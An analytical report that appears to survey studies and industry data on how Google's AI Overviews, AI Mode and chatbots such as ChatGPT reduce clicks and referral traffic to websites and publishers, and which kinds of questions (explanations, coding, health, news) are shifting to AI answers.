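Some websites gain from AI answers. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) found that AI Overviews raised the number of comments on Reddit by 12%. It compared ordinary communities with adult ones, which Google's AI doesn't cite. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that Reddit gained because it seldom ranks among the top links but is one of the sources that overviews cite most. Wikipedia already ranked near the top, so it had more to lose and less to gain. AI Mode later removed most of Reddit's gain for posts about personal experience.

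### When AI Mode replaces the links

Wang and colleagues also sent one group to AI Mode for every search, to test what happens if Google's links disappear altogether. The click-through rate fell by 18.8 percentage points, and people had about 0.9 fewer search sessions a day, from a base of 4.0. Trust fell, and some participants went to other search engines.

At the start of the study, participants used AI Mode by choice for only 0.6% of their searches. Nearly everyone in the AI Mode group therefore had just one week to get used to something they had almost never chosen. The results are a fair guide to what might happen if Google made AI Mode its only results page overnight, but a much weaker guide to how people who choose it behave.

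Agarwal and Sen's AI Mode group behaved similarly, clicking 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 in the group that used Google as usual. In the AI Mode group, 70% of searches led to no outside click, compared with 60% in the other group. They rated the search experience about 3 out of 5, while the other group rated it about 4. However, many dropped out or installed other extensions to get the ordinary page back, so Agarwal and Sen call this part of the study exploratory. They also counted a whole conversation as one search, which raises the number of clicks per search.

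Clicks are much rarer among people who use AI Mode voluntarily. TechWyse's *68% of U.S. Google Searches Ended Without a Click in Early 2026* cites a Semrush finding that 92–94% of AI Mode sessions end without a click to an outside website, compared with 70% in the experiment. The gap is most likely because people forced into AI Mode brought all their searches to it, including those for a particular shop or login page, while voluntary users bring questions that suit a written answer. As AI Mode spreads to more kinds of search, the share of its sessions that end without a click could fall even while websites lose more visits in total.

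### Why most searches ended without a click before AI

SparkToro's widely quoted figure, based on Similarweb's records of phone and desktop browsing, is that 68.01% of US Google searches ended without a click in the first four months of 2026. The share was already about 45% in 2016 and 49% in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and it was 60.45% in 2024. AI therefore can't account for the whole figure, though many people read it as a measure of AI's effect.

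Google has shown answers on the results page for more than a decade, including the weather, calculations, opening hours and extracts from websites. Search engineers call a search that succeeds without a click "good abandonment". *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) points out that a click, or the lack of one, can mean different things. Someone who clicks may land on a useless page, and someone who doesn't may have given up.

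Agarwal and Sen found that 72% of searches with an AI overview led to no outside click, compared with 54% when the extension hid the overview. So three-quarters of the zero-click searches with an overview would have ended without an outside click anyway.

SparkToro counts a search that leads straight to another Google search as zero-click, so a person who rewords a query twice before finding the answer on a website has made two zero-click searches. Stan Ventures' *68% of Google Searches Now End Without a Single Click* (2026) splits the 68% into 39% where the person stops and 29% where they search again. SparkToro also counts visits to Google Maps and YouTube as clicks, even though they don't go to outside websites. If only visits to outside websites counted as clicks, the zero-click share would be at least 70%.

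Most of the increase in zero-click searches since 2024 came from searches followed by another search, whose share rose by 7.2 points. The total increase is 7.6 points if we compare SparkToro's zero-click shares and 9.5 if we compare its figures for clicks, though the two should match. SparkToro says AI Overviews almost certainly caused the increase, and an overview may well prompt people to search again. But the number of people who look at the page and leave, which is what most readers understand by "zero-click", has hardly grown.

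The comparison across years is also rough because the data came from three companies' panels, one for 2016 and 2019, another for 2024 and a third for 2026. SparkToro assumed that a phone search ended after ten seconds of inactivity, so it may have missed clicks by people who read the page slowly. It left out the Google app, where it expects even fewer clicks.

One finding seems to conflict with the others. AdExchanger reports that, among search terms with AI Overviews, Semrush saw the zero-click rate fall from over 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October, and suggests that people may click more as they get used to AI answers. An equally plausible explanation is that Google extended overviews to searches where people would have clicked anyway.

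### Google's reply

Google says that AI Overviews lead people to search more, and that the clicks websites still get are of higher quality.

The first claim may be true. Google's own experiment found that overviews raised usage by more than 10% for the queries that trigger them. If that held for Agarwal and Sen's participants, people with overviews would have made about 4 more searches in two weeks than people without. They made 5 more, give or take 17, so the study was too small to confirm Google's figure or rule it out.

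But extra searches on that scale don't make up for the lost clicks. People click 0.38 times per search when an overview appears, instead of 0.61, so websites would need 61% more of those searches to get the same number of visits. With 10% more, they would still lose about 31% of those visits.

Reid's defence concerns Google's total clicks, and Search Engine Journal notes that the total can hold steady if searches grow fast enough to offset the fall in clicks per search. According to Search Engine Roundtable, SparkToro's 2024 study found 360 clicks to the open web per 1,000 US searches, and its 2026 study found 276. If both numbers are right, US searches would have had to grow by about 30% in roughly two years for total clicks to hold steady. Google is the only company that could publish the figures showing whether they did, and it hasn't published them.

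The experiment did not support the claim about quality. Agarwal and Sen found no difference between people who saw overviews and those who didn't in how long they stayed on the websites they clicked through to, or in how often they left quickly. Sussman (2025), in *Signals in the Clickstream*, found that visits from AI Mode were shorter and included fewer pages than those from ordinary Google searches, though the data cover only AI Mode's first three months.

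Even if the average visit had become longer, websites would not necessarily have gained anything. Suppose a gardening site gets ten visits a day from Google, six from people who read for five minutes and four from people who check one fact and leave. If an overview answers the four people's quick questions, the site's average visit gets longer, but it has the same six readers and four fewer visitors.

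Google also points to the links inside the overviews. Those links accounted for about 8% of all clicks in Agarwal and Sen's data, far too few to replace the clicks lost to the overviews.

Websites have nonetheless stayed in AI Overviews. On 31 August 2026, after an order from Britain's competition regulator, Google let every site remove itself from the overviews without losing its place in ordinary results. Liu studied 14,871 sites that block AI companies' crawlers and so had the most reason to leave. A week after the change, overviews were still citing more than 99.5% of them, and by mid-November there was no sign of sites leaving in large numbers. This isn't evidence that overviews help websites, because a site that opts out loses its link, while Google can still show an overview for the same search and cite a competitor.

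## Interpreting referral traffic and publishers' reports

The experiments on AI Overviews counted clicks as people left Google, while publishers count visits as people arrive at their sites. When someone follows a link, the browser normally passes the address of the previous page to the new site, and analytics software uses it to credit the visit to Google, Facebook or ChatGPT. Unlike the experiments and household panels, these records cover phones and many countries, but they can't show why someone didn't visit.

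Many of the published figures come from Chartbeat, which sells analytics software to news and media sites and can add up page views across thousands of clients. In March 2026, Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* used Chartbeat data to report that page views from Google Search had fallen 34% between December 2024 and December 2025. That report was accurate, and so were headlines seven months earlier that said Chartbeat's data showed Google traffic holding steady.

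Six questions explain most disagreements of this kind:

- Is the figure a share of traffic or a number of visits?
- Does "search" include Google Discover, the news feed in Google's phone apps?
- Which sites are in the sample, and did anyone choose them after the fact?
- Which months does it compare?
- Does it count only people, or bots as well?
- How many visits arrive with no recorded source?

### How "stable" became "down 40%"

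Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* (2025) described an analysis of 565 British and American news sites by Press Gazette, a trade publication about journalism. The reassuring finding was that search referrals grew as a share of the sites' total, from 15.5% in January 2019 to 19.0% in July 2025.

A source's share of a site's traffic can hold steady while the visits it sends fall, as long as visits from other sources fall too. Majid (2024), in *Facebook's referral traffic for publishers down 50% in 12 months*, reported that Facebook's referrals to news sites had halved in a year. Suppose a site gets 100 visits, 20 from Google and 20 from Facebook. If Facebook's visits drop to 10 and Google's to 18, Google accounts for 18 of 88 visits, or 20.5%. Its share has risen slightly although it sends 10% fewer visits.

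The 19% also included Discover, where Google suggests articles to people who haven't typed anything. Discover traffic is weak evidence of whether people still look things up and click. According to PPC Land, Google Search fell from about 8.5% of page views in Chartbeat's network at the start of 2024 to 5.8% in early February 2026, when Discover accounted for 14.9%. A combined figure hides most of the decline in Search.

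The data stopped in July 2025, and Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) reports that traffic from both Search and Discover fell, especially after mid-2025.

The newest count of visits is worse, with Google Search referrals to publishers down 40% in a year. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reported the count in September. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) adds that it covers hundreds of publishers from July 2025 to July 2026, and that the decline was twice as steep as the previous year's. Google Search referrals had therefore probably already fallen by about 20% in the year that ended with the "stable" headlines.

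| Published | What Chartbeat's data measured | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Share of traffic from search, including Discover | January 2019 to July 2025 | 15.5% to 19.0% |
| January 2026 | Google Search referrals | November 2024 to November 2025 | −33% |
| January 2026 | Google Search referrals | May 2023 to November 2025 | −21% |
| March 2026 | Google Search page views | December 2024 to December 2025 | −34% |
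| September 2026 | Google Search referrals | July 2025 to July 2026 | −40% |
| October 2026 | Share of North American page views from search | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 21% to 12% |

The last row is also a share. Southern (2026) warns in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* that a lower share alone doesn't show that search sent fewer page views. But Chartbeat says total traffic in its network held steady. If that was also true in North America, search sent about 43% fewer page views there, which is consistent with the 40%.

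*Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that search's share fell in nine of ten regions, including Northern Europe (19% to 13%) and Central Asia (53% to 33%), and rose in Africa (41% to 46%). These regional figures probably include Discover, since none was below 12% and Google Search's worldwide share was 5.8% in February.

### Which months, which sites

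The two January rows of the table describe the same data. University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* gives the one-year fall of 33%, across more than 2,500 sites, and Library Learning Space (2026) gives the 21% fall since May 2023. For both to be right, referrals in November 2024 must have been about 18% higher than in May 2023:

0.79 / 0.67 = 1.18

Comparisons that start in November 2024 exaggerate the decline, because people searched for news much more than usual during that month's US presidential election. The 40% fall from July 2025 to July 2026 is harder to attribute to news events, because July 2025 had no such election and July 2026 had the end of a football World Cup, which Chartbeat had expected to bring in readers.

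Comparing one quarter with the next is even less reliable. Britain's Association of Online Publishers studied eight large publishing groups and found that Google referrals fell 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. In *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*, Reeves (2026) projects that this traffic will halve by autumn 2027, assuming the same percentage fall every quarter. The 7.1% fall could be partly seasonal, and a comparison with the second quarter of 2024 would have shown whether it was.

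The choice of sites matters as much as the choice of months. Chartbeat found that search referrals fell 60% for small sites (1,000 to 10,000 page views a day), 47% for medium ones (up to 100,000) and 22% for large ones. Axios says these falls took two years, but a label in Chartbeat's own report reads "YoY" (year over year). Two years seems more likely, since Axios' *The digital world disruption* (2026) repeated that period in July. If so, small sites lost about 37% of their search referrals a year and large ones about 12%.

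Part of the gap between small and large sites could come from how Chartbeat sorted them by size. If it used their size at the end of the period, a medium site that lost most of its readers would be counted as a small site with a huge loss. Chartbeat's report doesn't give the date it used.

Press Gazette's study of the 50 largest American news sites has the opposite problem, because it picked the sites that were largest in July 2026 and so left out any that had collapsed before then. Even so, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic* that visits to the 50 sites fell 37% in two years, from 4.9 billion a month to 3.1 billion, and that visits from search fell 42%. Search's average share of visits was 31% in July 2023 and 30% in July 2026, so the share alone would not have revealed the decline.

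### Bots and visits with no source

AI companies use programs to fetch web pages, and a count of page views that includes these visits can rise while the number of readers falls. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, therefore reports human page views separately. They fell about 8% in 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

A visit can also arrive without the address of the previous page, as often happens with links in emails, messages and apps. Publishers call this "dark social". It grew from about 7% of Chartbeat's traffic in 2024 to 10% in January 2026. Chartbeat takes the growth as a sign that readers are enthusiastically sharing articles in private. Private sharing may explain some of the growth, but visits from links in chatbot apps could also be counted as dark social.

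This could matter a good deal for chatbots because their recorded traffic is so small. PPC Land reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT brought 0.02% of traffic to Chartbeat's sites. If a tenth of the 3-point rise in dark social came from ChatGPT's app, which nobody has shown, the true figure would be about 0.3%, or 16 times the reported one.

### What AI sends back

ChatGPT's referrals to Chartbeat's sites rose by more than 200% in 2025, but all chatbots together brought less than 1% of page views. Similarweb estimates the share at 0.4% of visits for the 50 American news sites, ranging from 0.2% at the New York Times to 1.7% at Reuters.

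Even 200% growth in AI visits can make up for only a small part of the visits lost from Google. If a gardening magazine gets 100,000 visits a month from Google and 500 from AI, and Google's visits fall by 34% while the AI visits triple, it loses 34,000 visits and gains 1,000.

| Visits a month | Before | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| From Google | 100,000 | 66,000 |
| From AI | 500 | 1,500 |
| Together | 100,500 | 67,500 |

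The magazine has lost 34,000 visits from Google and gained 1,000 from AI, which replaces about 3% of the loss. To replace all of it, AI visits would have to triple every year for almost three more years while Google visits stayed at 66,000.

The magazine would still get more page views from AI per article than a newspaper. Chartbeat counted 10.6 per article on home and garden sites, 8.6 on health sites and 4.8 on news sites. These figures don't support Chartbeat's conclusion that people who reach a news article from a chatbot get their answer and leave, because page views per article measure how many visits an article gets, not how long anyone stays. News sites also publish a lot of articles that nobody looks for a week later, which could lower their average.

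### What publishers say about themselves

Digital Content Next, a trade association of American publishers, asked its members about their Google Search referrals in 2025. Nineteen of about 40 reported figures for eight weeks in May and June. Their referrals fell by a median of 10% from a year earlier, with a fall of 7% for the twelve news companies and 14% for the seven others. Digiday's headline, *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic*, uses the top of the range, since most members lost between 1% and 25%. The association's members include the New York Times and Condé Nast, and their median loss is close to the 12% a year that Chartbeat's large sites lost.

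Other figures were chosen to show extreme cases. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator that click-through rates fell "by as much as 89%" in 2025, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Britain's Professional Publishers Association told the regulator about a lifestyle site's article on getting rid of an insect. The article stayed on Google's first page, but its click-through rate for one search fell 88%, from 5.1% to 0.6%. The association's members more often reported falls of 10% to 25%.

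Companies' own announcements are harder to compare, because each picks its own starting point.

- Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff. But Google's AI Overviews arrived only in May 2024, 25 months into those 36.
- Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the "decimation of search traffic".
- People Inc. told investors in late 2025 that lower search traffic had hurt its advertising revenue. On the same round of earnings calls, USA Today Co. and Ziff Davis reported small increases in traffic, as Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings* describes.
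- By August 2026, USA Today Co. was also attributing declines to search. Similarweb's estimate of visits to USA Today had dropped from 203.5 million in November 2024, the election month again, to 89.9 million in July 2026.
- Axios wrote in July 2026 that Google had "basically stopped" sending people to websites, its own included. The Chartbeat figure in the same article was a fall of 34%.

Statements to investors deserve a bit more weight than the others, since executives can get into legal trouble for misleading shareholders. But executives explaining a bad quarter still have a reason to blame Google rather than their company's own articles. The trade associations have a more direct interest. Digital Content Next's chief executive, Jason Kint, cited the traffic losses while arguing for a court order to separate Google's AI crawler from its search crawler. DMG Media gave its 89% figure to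 a regulator that was deciding whether publishers should get an opt-out.

Google has the opposite interest, as does Chartbeat to a lesser extent. In its report, Chartbeat says that traffic is "redistributing" rather than disappearing and advises publishers to work on keeping their readers, which its software helps them do.

Publishers can lose search visits without losing revenue. Condé Nast's chief executive said that search had fallen from a majority of the company's visits to a quarter, but its revenue rose in 2025 thanks to subscriptions, events and licensing.

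### What else could have caused the fall

Google regularly revises how it ranks pages, so AI isn't the only possible cause of a drop in traffic. It made a large revision in August 2024, three months after AI Overviews arrived in the United States, and a publisher that lost visitors that autumn can't easily tell how much of the loss each change caused. PPC Land reported that some publishers lost much of their Discover traffic within 48 hours of another update in December 2025, and readers are unlikely to have changed their habits that fast.

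Falling interest in news explains part of the drop in total traffic. Average weekly page views in Chartbeat's network fell 6% between 2024, a year of many elections, and 2025. Clarkson-Bennett (2026) argues in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* that direct visits to news sites had been falling for some time and that AI isn't the root cause of publishers' problems. Data on 30 large newspapers support this for the period up to May 2024, during which their direct visits fell while their visits from search stayed about the same. After that, both fell.

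SparkToro estimates that visits to the top million websites also fell 12.2% between 2022 and the third quarter of 2026, although 24% more people were online. *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users* (Rijo, 2026) lists apps, AI answers and an unusually high starting point after the pandemic as possible reasons.

Social media is a weaker alternative explanation for the numbers in this section. The collapse in Facebook referrals lowered publishers' total traffic but not their visits from Google. Social media would matter here only if people now look things up on TikTok or Instagram instead of using a search engine.

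The best evidence that AI caused the losses is which sites lost the most traffic. In the Digital Content Next survey, news sites lost half as much as other sites, though they should have lost more if people were just tired of news. PPC Land also cites data from Index Exchange, an advertising marketplace, covering 1,200 publishers. Requests for advertisements, which follow page views, fell about 7% on news sites and 40% to 50% on health and career sites. AI can answer a question about a rash or a cover letter more easily than it can replace a news report.

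But the spread of AI Overviews seems too small to explain the whole 40%. If overviews spread from 15% to 43% of American searches in a year, as Similarweb found, and each one cuts clicks by 38%, as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, clicks should have fallen by

1 − (1 − 0.43 × 0.38) / (1 − 0.15 × 0.38) = 11%

Publishers probably lost more than the average website, because many clicks on Google go to shops, banks and login pages that an overview can't replace. Still, a 40% fall is larger than the experiment's results would imply, even if overviews had gone from appearing on no searches to appearing on all of them. Chatbots, AI Mode, longer overviews and ranking changes may account for the rest, but referral data can't separate their effects.

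In line with this, the marketing agency Seer Interactive found that click-through also fell on searches without an overview, by 41% in a year. Some of that fall may only reflect a change in the mix of searches without an overview as overviews spread. UCLA Anderson Review reasonably calls the cause unclear.

### Blocking AI crawlers

Publishers who believe AI is taking their readers can use a file on their site, robots.txt, to ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away. About three-quarters of the large newspapers in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) made this request, mostly from mid-2023. The study used the staggered comparison described for households, measuring newspapers that blocked crawlers against those that had not yet done so or never did.

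Zhao and Berman found that newspapers that blocked AI crawlers lost traffic. The December 2025 version of their study got the most attention because it put the loss at 23% of all visits on Similarweb and 14% of visits by people in the Comscore panel. The April 2026 version puts the loss at about 7% within six weeks, with nearly the same estimate in data from Similarweb, Semrush and Comscore. The plausible range on Similarweb is a loss of 1% to 13%. In the Comscore panel it runs from a 14% fall to a 2% rise, so the loss of human readers is uncertain. After about 20 weeks, Zhao and Berman could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. They also found no loss among sites ranked 101st to 500th.

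The evidence comes from 30 newspapers, of which 24 blocked at some point and six never did. Careful tests showed that traffic wasn't already falling before the newspapers blocked, and that replacing the real blocking dates with random ones produced no similar fall.

The proposed explanation is less convincing. Chatbots sent newspapers almost no visitors before May 2024, so lost clicks can't explain a 7% fall. Zhao and Berman suggest instead that chatbots mentioned newspapers less often after those newspapers blocked AI crawlers, and that fewer people then thought of visiting them. But most chatbots then answered from their training data, and a block in August 2023 couldn't remove a newspaper from a model that had already finished training. Six weeks is also very little time for readers to stop thinking of a newspaper as well known as the New York Times. Newspapers may have made other changes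 when they blocked crawlers, such as stricter paywalls, which wouldn't necessarily show up in robots.txt.

The study still gives publishers no reason to expect that blocking brings readers back, and little reason to fear losing AI referrals, which are a fraction of a percent of visits. Licensing matters more. Ezra Eeman of the news publishers' association WAN-IFRA suggests protecting premium journalism and leaving the free articles open. He also imagines publishers using their citations to negotiate, for example by telling an AI company that they appear in 80% of its answers.

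Blocking OpenAI's crawler has no effect on AI Overviews, and Google's opt-out from those came too late for the study to cover.

### From referrals to use

Because chatbots send so few visitors, people sometimes conclude that hardly anybody uses them to look things up. Suppose ChatGPT sends a site 1% as many visits as Google does. ChatGPT doesn't therefore have 1% of Google's use, since its users leave for a website much less often. Dividing each side's visits by its referral incidence, which Shi and colleagues put at 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries, corrects for this:

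1% × (31.1 / 5.4) = 5.8%

By this calculation, referrals understate ChatGPT use almost sixfold. But the result, 5.8 ChatGPT sessions for every 100 Google queries, compares different units, and other choices in the calculation give different results.

| What the calculation compares | ChatGPT use, if it sends 1% as many visits |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT sessions with Google queries | 5.8 per 100 |
| ChatGPT prompts with Google queries, at 1.2 to 1.9 prompts a session | 7 to 11 per 100 |
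| Information-seeking ChatGPT sessions with Google queries, if these are half of all sessions and produce all the clicks | 2.9 per 100 |
| ChatGPT sessions with Google sessions, using the incidence of each tool when people used it on its own (3.9% and 55%) | 14 per 100 |

The 1% is only an example. Among the 50 American news sites, AI accounts for 0.4% of visits and search for 30%. AI traffic is therefore about 1.3% of search traffic, which implies roughly 8 chatbot sessions per 100 searches. In Chartbeat's network, ChatGPT accounts for 0.02% and Google Search for 5.8%, a ratio of about 0.3%, which implies only 2 sessions per 100 searches. The first result fits the estimates of 6% to 9% from usage counts, and the second is well below them. Site owners who do this calculation with their own logs can expect similar variation, particularly if ChatGPT seldom cites their kind of site.

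Growth in referrals is an equally poor guide to growth in use. In Similarweb's data, the share of American ChatGPT prompts with a citation roughly quadrupled between June 2025 and May 2026. If clicks rise in line with citations, ChatGPT's referrals would have roughly quadrupled even if the number of prompts had stayed the same.

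## Sorting questions by how readily they move

Advertising data from 1,200 publishers suggests that health and career websites have lost a much larger share of their page views than news sites. Some questions evidently move to AI far more readily than others, and an average hides the difference. For example, a chatbot can explain what "escrow" means but can't log someone in to their bank account.

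### Three reasons to search, and a simpler test

The best-known way to sort searches comes from *A taxonomy of web search* (Broder, 2002), which divides them by what the person wants. Broder drew on his work at AltaVista, a leading search engine of the time.

- Navigational: to reach a particular website, as when someone types "Greyhound Bus" to find the company's home page.
- Informational: to learn something that is already on one or more web pages, as with "normocytic anemia".
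- Transactional: to do something on a website, such as shop, download a song or search a business directory.

Broder estimated the size of each class in two ways. A 2001 pop-up survey of AltaVista users, with 3,190 usable answers, suggested that 24.5% of searches were navational, about 39% informational and about 36% transactional. Broder also read 400 queries from AltaVista's log and classed 20% as navigational, 48% as informational and 30% as transactional. Only about a tenth of the people who saw the survey answered it, and Broder called inferring intent from a query "usually a wild guess".

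By either method, fewer than half of searches were attempts to learn something. AI answers may still affect the rest, because Broder's classes don't match neatly with what chatbots do. Gholami and colleagues applied the classes to the chatbot conversations of the people whose browsers they recorded. Most conversations were informational, but the researchers had to add classes for companionship and creative work, and creative work was the second-largest class. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out that conversations also change course. Someone may ask what a heat pump is, then which model suits a small house, then where to buy it.

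Shi and colleagues sort searches by whether an answer can meet the need or only the website can, which works better here. Searches in the same Broder class can fall on either side. A search for an online calculator is transactional, but a chatbot can do the sum. A search for last night's goals is informational, but no written answer replaces the video. Someone who types "Greyhound Bus" may only want to know whether there is a late bus to Memphis, and then an answer is enough.

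The test shows which questions can move, but how many have moved also depends on whether people trust the answers and think to ask a chatbot.

### What people ask chatbots

The largest study of chatbot questions is by researchers at OpenAI and Harvard. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model labelled the messages, so no person read them. It sorted them by intent:

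- Asking means seeking information or advice, such as "What was the inflation rate last year?"
- Doing means having ChatGPT produce something, such as a more formal version of an email.
- Expressing covers messages that do neither.

Towards the end of the period, 52% of ChatGPT messages were asking, 35% doing and 14% expressing. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives 49%, 40% and 11% for the whole sample. The figures differ because the share of asking messages was growing.

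The study also sorted messages by topic. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*, "seeking information" rose from 14% to 24% of conversations in a year, while writing fell from 36% to 24%. Seeking information covers facts about people, places and things, as well as products and recipes, and is the topic most like web search. The largest topic, at about 29%, was practical guidance, which includes tutoring, health advice and how-to questions.

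The intent category "asking" covers several topics, and only about four in ten asking messages resemble an ordinary lookup. Asking accounted for 49% of all messages in the sample. Seeking information made up about 21% of messages, and nine in ten of those were asking, which gives 19 of the 49 points. Practical guidance made up 28%, and seven in ten of those were asking, which gives another 20 points. So another four in ten asking messages sought tailored advice, such as a training plan for someone with a bad knee. Without a chatbot, some of those people would have searched and read a general article, while others would have asked a friend or done nothing.

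*Search Arena* (2025) classed only 19.3% of prompts as factual lookups, even though the chatbots people were trying out had web access.

Two companies have published newer data, each covering only its own product. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that asking is still the largest use outside work, while people at work are more than twice as likely as others to have ChatGPT do something. Anthropic (2026) found that personal use of Claude rose from 35% to 42% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026.

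One academic study seems to contradict the growth in asking. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, totaling 202,590 conversations. Asking was the most common intent throughout, but between each person's first three active months and their last three, its share fell by 10.6 percentage points, while the share of expressing rose by 13.7 points.

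Much of that shift may come from how the conversations were labeled. One of the researchers read 400 of the "expressing" conversations in full and found that nearly all contained a request for information, advice or help. In one, a user lists symptoms and then asks what a newly prescribed medicine does. The share of messages that are questions can also fall while the number of questions rises. Someone who goes from 100 messages a month, 60 of them questions, to 200 messages, 100 of them questions, asks 40 more questions even though the share drops by 10 points. The participants were paid online workers, many of them students, so the figures are a weak guide to their countries as a whole.

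### Explanations and homework

A chatbot's answer is usually enough when someone wants something explained. In Bain's survey, 53% of chatbot users said they would choose a chatbot over a search engine to understand a complex topic, and 45% said they would for a quick fact. Schoolwork is a large part of this. Coursework made up about 20% of the conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, almost the same share as paid work. On Claude, it fell from 19% in November to 12% in February 2026, though some of that drop reflects winter holidays. Not all of this use replaces search, since a student who has a chatbot write an essay isn't looking anything up, and one who asks it to check an equation might once have asked a classmate.

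Chatbots mostly explain things without searching the web. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) tested 80 prompts from real users and found that ChatGPT searched the web for only 2 of the 55 informational prompts, compared with 18 of the 23 commercial ones. The sample is small, but the gap is very large. Any count limited to web searches, as OpenAI's "one-fifth" probably is, therefore includes most shopping questions but leaves out most explanations, which move to chatbots more easily.

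Relying on training alone seems to do little harm for this kind of question. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same 1,000 prompts and had another model grade the answers. When OpenAI's model could search but did not, its answers averaged 3.97 out of 5 for factual accuracy. When it did search, they averaged 3.50, and its answers to those same prompts averaged 2.81 with search switched off. The model was fairly good at identifying questions it could answer without searching.

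As a rough middle estimate, chatbots and AI Overviews now settle about 40 of every 100 requests for an explanation that people would once have put to a search engine. The estimate assumes that chatbots settle 20, a little above the 17% that the survey calculation gave for questions of all kinds. It also assumes that the other 80 go to Google and that 60% of those, or 48, show an AI Overview. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 72% of searches with an overview ended without a visit to an outside website, against 54% when the overview was hidden. If overviews settled only the extra 18 percentage points, they would add about 9 questions, and if they settled the whole 72%, they would add about 35. The total is therefore between 29 and 55.

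Wikipedia is a useful check because many people go there for explanations. Its human page views fell about 8% in 2025, and in an earlier comparison Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimated that AI Overviews had reduced search visits by about 5%. If 40% of explanatory questions had moved and Wikipedia's readers were typical, the fall should have been several times larger.

The gap has plausible explanations. The 8% covers a single year and readers worldwide, including many who saw few AI answers. Many of these questions had also stopped producing visits before AI arrived, because Google already showed Wikipedia extracts on its results page. Still, Wikipedia's modest losses are the best argument for a low estimate of about 20%.

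### Coding

Coding questions move to chatbots unusually easily because programmers can check an answer by running the code. The shift is visible on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. According to its public records, new questions fell from roughly 100,000 in the month ChatGPT came out to a few thousand a month by the end of 2025.

New questions on Stack Overflow had already roughly halved from their 2014 peak before ChatGPT was released. To try to separate ChatGPT's effect from this older trend, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the early ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on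 Stack Overflow had fallen about 25% relative to those sites. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back alike, and the quality of posts didn't change, so ChatGPT wasn't just replacing beginners' questions.

A fall in Stack Overflow posts is a poor measure of a fall in searches. Most programmers who used the site never posted anything. They searched Google for an error message, read an existing answer, and would have posted only if that failed. New questions could therefore nearly vanish while many searches continued. Some questions have also disappeared rather than moved to chatbots, because coding agents fix errors in the programs they write and nobody has to ask.

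Technical help fell from nearly 12% of ChatGPT messages to about 5% in the year to mid-2025, but programmers increasingly use specialised tools instead. Coding was still 35% of Claude use in February 2026, with a growing part of it in Anthropic's coding agent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. OpenAI leaves its coding agent, Codex, out of its usage figures, and says in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that technical work is probably shifting there.

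Programmers still open web pages. Shi and colleagues found that 13.6% of ChatGPT sessions led to an outside visit when the surrounding browsing was mostly on developer sites, the highest rate for any context and two and a half times the average. Official documentation is still useful when an answer is wrong or out of date. A middle estimate of 70% allows for these visits and for the gap between posting and searching.

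### Health

A chatbot can explain a blood test result or a side effect, but it can't examine anyone or write a prescription. Most of the health questions people ask call for explanation. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses conversations from the same four countries as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, apparently from the same collection. Health's share of conversations ranged from 5.4% in Pakistan to 11.6% in Brazil. General health information was the largest category in all four countries, at 28% to 49% of health conversations, while questions about symptoms and about managing a condition together made up roughly a third.

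Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report higher health shares for the same countries, at 10.1% of Indian conversations and 17.3% of Brazilian ones, compared with 7.1% and 11.6%. They grouped conversations by similarity instead of labelling each for health intent, so their health theme probably includes more talk of fitness and wellbeing. Differences in method alone can be expected to produce gaps of this size between studies.

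These figures show that people ask chatbots about health, but not that they use search engines less. In the survey for *ReLay* (2026), 94% of 128 participants looked for health information on websites, 60% asked professionals and 42% used AI tools, so many used more than one source. The sample was small and keener on AI than most people, with 37% using it daily.

The strongest sign of displacement is the 40% to 50% fall in advertisement requests on health and career sites. That figure is better used as a high estimate, because it combines two kinds of site and Google's ranking changes may have caused some of the fall. People also have more reason to check a medical answer than a historical one. A middle estimate of 30% for health questions, somewhat below the one for explanations, seems fair.

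### News

The evidence on news conflicts because "news" covers two kinds of question, what has just happened and what it means.

AI answers have made little headway on questions about very recent events. The Reuters Institute notes that Google turns AI Overviews off for some news searches, particularly on breaking stories, and shows a row of news articles instead. In the institute's British test searches about the Iran war, queries about the latest events brought up no overview, but queries about the background did. Only 1% of Americans prefer chatbots for news, and Shi and colleagues found that ChatGPT sessions were less likely than Google searches to occur while people were reading news.

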